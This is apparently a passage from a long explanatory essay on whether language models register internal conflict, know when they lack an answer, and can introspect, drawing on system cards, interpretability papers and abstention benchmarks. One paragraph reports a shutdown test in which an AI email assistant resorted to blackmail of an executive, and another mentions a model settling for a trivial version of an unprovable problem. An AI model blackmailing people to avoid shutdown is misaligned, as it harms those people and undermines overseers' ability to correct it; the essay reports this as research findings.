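H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ 7

H is 0 when one rating has all the probability and 1 when all seven are equally likely. For a model that divides its probability equally between two ratings, H is about 0.36. From this they calculated two measures of uncertainty:

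calibration gap = stated confidence − (1 − H)

entropy shift = |H after the challenge − H before it|

If the model that is split between two ratings says it is 95 per cent confident, its calibration gap is 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31. Qi and Lerman compared both measures with how far the rating moved, divided by the strength of the challenge. The correlations were:

| Model | Calibration gap | Entropy shift |
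|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Only the correlations of 0.18 and 0.19 were larger than chance would readily produce, and they account for just 3 or 4 per cent of the variation. Each model's 192 results come from only 12 claims, so they provide less independent evidence than results from 192 separate claims would. Qi and Lerman conclude that a different kind of uncertainty matters in each model, but Qwen's two correlations are too close to be strong evidence that one kind matters more in that model.

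Even a strong correlation would not show that a model registers a conflict. The entropy shift does not distinguish between a model becoming more certain and becoming less certain. It is also calculated from the same probabilities as the rating, so the two may move together for that reason alone. A model can also be uncertain because it lacks information. Qi and Lerman claim only an association, and suggest changing the internal uncertainty directly as a next step.

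### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more striking conflict seen during training, called "answer thrashing", in which the model's written reasoning goes back and forth between two answers. In one transcript, while calculating the area of a triangle, the model reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", suggested that a demon had possessed it, and derived 24 again before giving 48 as its final answer.

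The right answer to the problem was 24, but the training data listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers traced the output back through the features that contributed to it and found a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. A tool that describes activations in words also reported that the standard answer was 48.

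This is good evidence of two conflicting states: a memorised answer that was ready before any calculation, and a calculation that contradicted it. They may not both be beliefs, though. The model repeatedly identified 24 as correct, so 48 looks more like a habit. Dissonance theory predicts that the model would persuade itself that 48 was right, but in the published extracts it ends up answering 48 without giving a reason for it.

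The model also registered the conflict, since it commented on the mistake and tried to correct it. But it may have noticed the conflict by reading its own text. Each time it wrote 48, the number entered the context window alongside the derivation of 24, so the mismatch was visible there. Researchers could test this by changing 48 to 24 in the transcript as soon as the model writes it. If the model still reacted as though it had made a mistake, it would have detected the conflict in some other way.

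Several features related to emotion were active during thrashing. One seems to represent panic and anxiety, but it was also active in many other long pieces of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this feature was active for a relevant reason in about 0.5 per cent of all reinforcement learning episodes, with or without visible distress, but gives no separate figure for those without it. The feature may indicate a state that the text doesn't show, or it may respond to long, difficult reasoning in general, in which case "panic" is too specific a name.

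A frustration feature was also active in some cases of thrashing, and when the model could not solve an integral because every method led back to I = I. No memorised answer seems to have interfered with the integral, so this feature probably tracks difficulty rather than conflict. A feature for admitting slips, such as typing errors, is closer to a signal of conflict and was active in many of the thrashing transcripts.

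Before releasing the model, Anthropic interviewed three instances of it and asked about thrashing. One described the situation as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", and said that if it had experiences at all, this could be a genuinely bad one. It had no access to the activations from those training episodes, so it was presumably responding to a description. That makes its comment an argument about what such a conflict might involve rather than an introspective report.

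The argument has some force, but McCarthy's heating system was in a similar position when its valve stuck. Unlike the heating system, Claude registered its own failure. That makes it a better candidate for dissonance, but noticing a failure does not have to be unpleasant.

### Thrashing and frustration in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) revised the explanation for thrashing. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, so wrong answers in the training data could not be the only cause. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences more generally can cause it. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovered.

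The researchers averaged the model's activations over 40 cases. Activation along the directions for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer and stayed high until it recovered, while "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. A reaction to conflict would have roughly this timing, but a model that noticed the mistake by reading its own text would show the same pattern. The angry words the model writes while thrashing could also activate these directions.

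Similar directions respond to plain failure. In one case, a tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around this. The "frustrated" direction peaked early, while the "desperate" direction built up gradually. In another, the model was trying to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" direction fell when it settled for a trivial version of the problem, then rose again when it doubted that this would work. People also feel relief when they find a way out of a difficulty, whether or not they had contradicted themselves.

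Anthropic's later system cards measure related behaviour. The company found more sustained uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.8 and more outbursts of frustration in Mythos 5, and was still unsure of the root cause. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defined sustained uncertainty as settling on an answer and then changing it at least ten times. This behaviour never appeared in more than 4 per cent of the Opus 5 training transcripts that Anthropic sampled, but it had appeared in more than 10 per cent early in Opus 4.8's post-training.

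These percentages measure something broader than thrashing, so they do not show that thrashing had become more common. In one transcript, Opus 5 switched answers 30 times on a probability problem, mostly between 1/3 and 2/5, while writing "ARGH" and "GRRRR". Both answers were defensible, and the model was alternating between two readings of the question, whereas Opus 4.6 had worked out the right answer and failed to write it.

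### Whether emotion-related features change behaviour

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested what such directions do in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

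A direction built in this way might detect only emotional words such as "devastated". *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) raises this objection against earlier studies of emotion in language models. Sofroniew and colleagues addressed it with messages that differed only in a number, such as the amount of Tylenol a user had taken for back pain. The emotion directions' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

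They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had been equally likely to choose either of two activities would choose the steered one 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" direction added and 15 per cent of the time with the "hostile" one.

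The researchers steered with 35 emotion directions. The effects closely followed how strongly each direction had correlated with the model's preferences beforehand (r = 0.85), so general disturbance from steering would not explain the results.

The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a test in which an AI email assistant learned that it faced shutdown and found compromising information about the executive responsible. The model chose blackmail in 22 per cent of cases. Steering the model by strengthening a "despair" direction raised this rate, and strengthening a "calm" direction lowered it.

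Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any experience. They also found that the directions follow the emotion relevant at that point in the text and keep no lasting record of how Claude or anyone else feels. An active "panic" direction therefore does not show that the panic is Claude's.

Choosing activities and resorting to blackmail also differ from dealing with a contradiction. To test whether these directions are connected with dissonance, researchers could weaken the "outraged" or "stubborn" direction while a model is thrashing and see whether it settles on an answer sooner or later than usual. A change would suggest that the state influences how the model handles the conflict, as discomfort does in Festinger's theory.

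### From a feature to a felt conflict

Even if that experiment worked, only some theories of consciousness would count the state as discomfort. Asking the model would not settle the matter either, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to fit a document it calls a constitution, part of which describes Claude's nature. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, conducted 259 interviews with early versions of Mythos Preview. Its findings, which Anthropic published, were that the model's statements about itself closely reflected that part of the document. The model also said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

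Training could also suppress such statements. The blogger thezvi suspects in *Claude Opus 5* that something discourages the model from claiming to be conscious in Anthropic's assessments. Opus 5 estimated a 41 per cent chance that it has interests that matter morally, but this fell to between 15 and 35 per cent when it had access to internal documents and a draft of its system card. The model may have had good reasons to revise its estimate, but the estimate depends too much on what the model has read to be a good measure of what it feels.

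The objection is weaker against thrashing. Anthropic presumably did not train Claude to blame a demon, and the outbursts are unlike its careful descriptions of itself in interviews, where it often says it has "something that functions like" an emotion. The company also says it never used scores from its probes as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, so training had less chance to shape the activations than the words. But pretraining could explain both the outbursts and the activations. People who keep making the same mistake swear, joke and write in capitals, and a model that has learned to predict their writing would plausibly represent frustration in the same situations.

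Mythos 5 repeatedly asked researchers to check its statements against its internal states, but this is hard. In one conversation, a writer furious about errors in a draft sent the model abuse. In its visible reasoning, the model described the complaints as legitimate. A probe for anxiety flagged the conversation, and a tool that puts activations into words described the user as manipulative and abusive. Neither word appears in the conversation, so the model may have had a reaction that it did not express. But the messages were plainly hostile, so the tool could have described the user that way even if the model had no negative reaction.

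## Whether a model can tell that it lacks an answer

A language model asked for a birthday it does not know could say so, guess or look it up. To say "I don't know" at the right times, it needs some sign that it lacks the answer. Researchers have found several possible signs, but some may reflect only how hard a question looks, which would not be self-knowledge.

### The probability of an answer

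The most direct candidate is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. For an answer of n tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities:

P(answer | question) = P(x₁ | question) × P(x₂ | question, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | question, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, the answer's probability is their product, about 0.86. For a stranger's birthday, the model might give each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.003. That even spread is a sign of ignorance, but the software that picks tokens will still pick a date unless something makes the model refuse when the spread is so even.

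In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

An answer's probability is a poor guide to whether a model knows it when the answer can be worded in many ways. A model might divide its probability between "Lisbon", "In Lisbon" and "She was born in Lisbon", so no single wording looks likely even though all three mean the same thing. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

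### Agreement in meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method has these steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Use a language model to check whether each pair of answers implies the other, and group those that do.
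3. Work out the share of the answers, or of their total probability, that falls in each group c. Call this p(c).
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), over all the groups.

The result is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Suppose a model answers "Where was she born?" ten times:

| Answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
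|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon" (4), "In Lisbon" (3), "Lisbon, Portugal" (3) | 1.57 | 0 |
| "Lisbon" (4), "Porto" (3), "Madrid" (3) | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The wordings vary equally in both rows, but only the second row suggests that the model is guessing.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error stored in the weights, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time and the score is 0. The score can also be high when the model isn't missing any knowledge, for example when a request has many correct answers, such as naming any mountain in Peru.

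The method also needs outside software to compare ten separate runs, and a model writing a single reply has no access to the other nine. However, Kossen and colleagues later trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single run. So the activations contain some information about how much the answers would vary, and other parts of the model could in principle use it.

### A trained estimate of whether the model knows

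An early study at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), tested two other signals. For one, the researchers showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". This worked better when the model also saw several other answers it had given to the same question.

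For the other signal, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict its own success from the question alone. They had it answer each training question 30 times. If 21 answers were right, the model should learn to give that question a P(IK) of about 0.7. The trained model could partly predict its success on new kinds of question, but it was often overconfident or underconfident. P(IK) also rose when the researchers put a relevant document in the context window, so it reflected the information available to the model at the time and not just the topic.

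These models predate ChatGPT, but researchers still use similar methods. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows each model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent), without explaining its choice.

### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

The signals above are mostly measurements that researchers make. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, describes a mechanism within Claude 3.5 Haiku itself that controls whether the model answers questions about people.

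By default, the model refuses to answer, because any prompt in the form of a user's question to an assistant activates features associated with being unable to answer. If the question names a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, it also activates features for familiar names, which suppress the refusal, and other features supply "basketball". If the question is about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, little suppresses the refusal, and the model replies that it doesn't know who he is.

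To test this account, the researchers strengthened the familiarity features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then stopped refusing and said that he played chess, although it still had no information about him.

The same failure can happen without any steering. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to say "I don't know" if it was unsure. It named a famous image recognition paper by other people. Apparently the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not retrieve the title of a paper he had written. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features, the model declined to name a paper.

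A model can recognise a name without retrieving the fact asked for, because the two processes need different information. Recognition needs only the name, whereas retrieving a paper's title requires both the name and the relation "wrote". Recognition therefore gives much the same result for every question about Karpathy, whether it concerns his papers, his birthplace or his first pet. People, too, can recognise a face without remembering where they have seen it, but they can usually tell that they don't remember, whereas a model that relies on familiarity alone has no way to detect the failure.

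In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions in Google's Gemma 2 models for films, cities and songs as well as sports players. Steering with these directions made a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. It also disrupted the later steps that normally carry facts about a name to the answer, so recognition and retrieval are not completely independent. Both studies examined models from 2024, and newer models may be better at checking whether retrieval has succeeded.

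### Honest percentages and useful ones

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a research survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways a signal can be good, calibration and sensitivity. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Other researchers call it discrimination.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 60 per cent. System B gives its right answers 95 per cent and its wrong answers 85 per cent.

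| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Discrimination, or AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |

To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, use ten groups and this formula:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

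For System B this is 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. System B overstates its confidence, yet a user who ignored every answer below 90 per cent would be left with only right ones. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for deciding when to abstain. If a system discriminates well, developers can correct poor calibration by rescaling its percentages, but rescaling can't make System A discriminate.

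A model can score well on some measures of self-knowledge without being able to tell which problems it can solve. AwarenessBench measures calibration, but it also asks models whether they know how to solve a problem they have just attempted, and counts the share of problems on which they say "yes" after a right answer or "no" after a wrong one. On problems so hard that a model gets only 10 per cent right, it could score 90 per cent by always saying "no".

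The wording of a model's ordinary replies is a weak signal of whether it lacks an answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with key information removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34 per cent of the time when the question was incomplete. They answered the rest, and 52 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for the complete questions.

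The models hedged 25 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones, using phrases such as "I think". As a predictor of wrong answers, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Discarding every hedged answer would have reduced the share of wrong answers only from about 44 per cent to 40 per cent. The models did not reliably hedge wrong answers to incomplete questions more than wrong answers to complete ones, even though answering an incomplete question, such as one about "this chief", requires guessing which chief the user means.

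The models may still have had a better internal signal. Sadi and colleagues could not see token probabilities, and they set the models to reason as little as possible or not at all. Hedging is also partly a style that training encourages or discourages.

Other evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that, by most measurements, language models have a weak to moderate ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They also report that overconfidence is common, though models were underconfident on one coaching task. In some small studies, often with fewer than 50 examples, models made this distinction better than people did, for example when predicting the results of American football games.

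### Why models guess anyway

Even a model with a good signal may not use it. Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both main stages of training.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its pretraining text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is an estimate of how much the text leaves out. If many appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, with probability of at least 99 per cent,

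error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. With s = 0.2, the 364 wrong dates for each birthday and 100 million examples, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, so such a model would give a false birthday at least 18 per cent of the time or nearly so.

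Good calibration, in the sense that matters for pretraining, can therefore produce falsehoods. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates represents its ignorance accurately, but whichever date it gives will almost certainly be wrong. It could avoid this by always answering "I don't know", but then it would match its training text badly and δ would be large. The result therefore applies to pretrained models that imitate text, and does not show that false answers are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never make a false statement if it used a list of answers and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

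Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that it partly does. But the tests developers use to compare models often reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, and abstaining scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

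*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their preferences learn to sound confident.

These incentives give developers a reason to produce models that guess, but any particular model may guess for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a measurement showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The change fits their account, but other effects of reinforcement learning could also have caused it.

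### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they need to be to answer. The instructions would set a threshold t, such as 0.75. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

Let p be the model's chance of being right. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

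Answering pays when this is more than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

So the model gains by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' paper gives 2 for this case, but that penalty would put the threshold at two thirds.) The expected scores are:

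| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | Grading with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, which makes the calculation the same as for the monkeys that could skip a trial. There is no penalty for a wrong answer when t is 0, so the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

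A model needs both abilities to score well under this rule. System A, which is 60 per cent sure of every answer, would abstain on every question at t = 0.75 and score 0. System B would answer every question, because its confidence never falls below 85 per cent, and would score 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. If its developers corrected the percentages, it would answer only the 60 questions it got right.

A related method rewards a model during training for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a Brier score from the reward for being right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the simplest version, a right answer receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q². If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right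 30 per cent of the time receives an average of 0.09 if it states 30 per cent confidence, and −0.40 if it states 100 per cent.

This training rewards a model for giving its best answer and accurately stating how likely that answer is to be correct. A model could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0, but that would earn 0. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is never less than 0.

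### How often the newest models abstain

The testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of difficult factual questions that lets models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version released in October 2026, reports accuracy over all the questions and a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, as in the rule above with t = 0.5.

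Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. From these figures one can work out roughly how each model responded and how it would have scored with t = 0.75:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 45 |
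| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 2 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gave more right answers, but Carbon was much better at declining when it didn't have one. The last column is only illustrative, because nobody told the models that they would lose three points for a mistake. Fable might have declined more often if it had been told.

Carbon's result is good evidence that it discriminated between questions it could answer and questions it couldn't. About 93 per cent of its definite answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have had to know roughly 93 per cent of all the answers, far above the best accuracy any model achieved. Something must therefore have distinguished the questions it answered from those it declined, but we can't tell what from the score. It could be the model's confidence or the obscurity of the topic.

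A low hallucination rate alone is weaker evidence, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly.

Results from September, on an earlier set of questions, show how a model can gain accuracy just by answering more. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions and got 67.2 per cent right, compared with 65.4 per cent for Fable 5. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. As shares of all the questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level. With t = 0.75, the same change would have lowered the net score by 3.6 points.

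OpenAI's models have improved in a different way. At their highest reasoning settings, the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis says accuracy did not fall. So Astra replaced many wrong answers with refusals or partial answers without losing right ones. This could be because it has a better signal of when it lacks an answer, or because it acts on that signal more often.

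Developers' own figures can be much lower. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2 per cent the same day. OpenAI also corrected the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. It said the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. These figures are not comparable with the 51 per cent from Artificial Analysis, because that measure leaves out every question the model got right and so concentrates on those it found hardest.

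### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering helps most when a model can work the answer out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned two or three in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, one. Reasoning can't derive a birthday that was missing from the training text, so on such questions it can help only by making the model more likely to recognise that it lacks the answer.

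The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models make fewer false claims in longer answers. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. GPT-5 made false claims in 71.8 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8 per cent, but GPT-5.2 Thinking is also newer, so reasoning may not explain the difference. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

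More reasoning also tended to produce longer answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 77 per cent chance of containing no errors, and one with twenty claims has a 36 per cent chance. A model can therefore get a larger share of its claims right while more of its answers contain a mistake.

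Web search had a clearer benefit, reducing the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60 to 30 per cent. On research questions, it reduced citations of nonexistent sources from 38.6 to 7 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of cases still contained claims that the cited source did not support. In those cases the model found a source but made up information missing from it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Karpathy and made up the rest.

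Reasoning can make a model worse at judging its own answers. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which long reasoning improved accuracy but weakened the link between confidence and correctness, and another in which reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. One possible explanation is that after a model has argued for a wrong answer, the argument stays in its context window and counts as evidence for that answer. Researchers could test this by asking for the model's confidence twice, once with the reasoning in the window and once with only the question and the final answer.

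## Whether a model's judgement of its limits draws on its own states

Gemini 4 Carbon may have scored highly for abstention because it checks what it knows, or because it has learned which kinds of question nearly every model gets wrong. The score doesn't show which, and only the first would involve detecting something about its own state. In the second case, the model would be like a teacher who can predict a pupil's failures by knowing which exam questions are hard, without access to the pupil's memory.

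Researchers have tried to test whether a model's judgement of its limits draws on its own states by comparing what the model reports about itself with what an outsider could work out. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers define introspection differently and ask models to judge different things.

### What would count as introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done, so they treat the description as an imitation of human writers.

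They do accept a second case as introspection. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, and the model has no direct access to it. Gemini correctly estimated that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its replies. The setting was causally connected to Gemini's report because it had affected the replies, which in turn affected the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they repeated the temperature test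 on four models, the models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

An advantage over outsiders may not be enough for introspection either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging a film review to be positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Like Carruthers in the debate about animals, they also require an introspective report to come from a state that represents another of the model's states.

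### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model is given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and has to name the second letter of the word it would write next. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had learned only patterns in its own answers, the second should have been able to learn them too. On new tasks, the predictions were right this often:

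| Model whose answers were predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability does not explain the result. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other questions. They did not train it further to predict itself, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7 per cent.

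Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the letter. This would explain why models failed to predict details of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-prediction also gave no advantage on a question closer to self-knowledge, whether a model would change its answer when challenged. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues note that a model that simulates its own answer has an advantage over outsiders but does not have to represent anything about itself.

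Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models without special training. They took pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical, and measured each model's preference directly:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They also asked the model in words which sentence was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. The answers correlated only weakly with the model's own probabilities, never above 0.25. They fit those probabilities no better than they fit the probabilities of a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. The results were similar when the models chose between two possible next words.

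They suspect that Binder and colleagues' models were too different from each other for a fair comparison. GPT-4o may be bad at predicting Llama because a different company built it from different data. Binder and colleagues partly answer this by showing that GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving, at 35.2 per cent, after about 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour. But a model nearly identical to Llama would have been a stronger test.

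### Tests that need no self-report

A model's statements about its own confidence may only imitate human ones. Animals make no such statements, so researchers test their confidence by letting them skip hard trials, as with the monkeys that judged lines. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this kind of test into two games for language models.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on some earlier questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. Suppose the model and the teammate would each get 60 out of 100 questions right. The team would score about 60 if the model always answered or always delegated. If the model delegated exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong, and the teammate got 60% of those right, the team would score 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84.

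Ackerman had already tested the models on the same science and general-knowledge questions, and used those results to check whether they chose to answer the ones they had got right. The analysis controlled for features such as a question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The spread of a model's token probabilities in the earlier test predicted its choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

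The models often relied at least as much on how a question looked as on their own states, and this sometimes misled them. Several delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks it to choose a different one. The model can do this reliably only by working out what it would have said before. Many models changed their answers more often than when told that the earlier answer had been lost, but even the best changed only about half as much as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman ruled out simpler strategies, such as choosing at random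 or picking an implausible option, on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

These results are better evidence than a chatbot saying it is unsure, because the model has to use its confidence to make a decision. However, Ackerman did not control for how other language models did on each question. A model could therefore do fairly well in the Delegate Game by recognising questions that language models generally get wrong, even if people find them easy.

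### Concepts planted in the activations

Researchers can check a model's report about an internal state more easily if they created that state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments in which Claude models were told that researchers could inject thoughts into them. On some trials, Lindsey then added a direction for a concept such as "dust" to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

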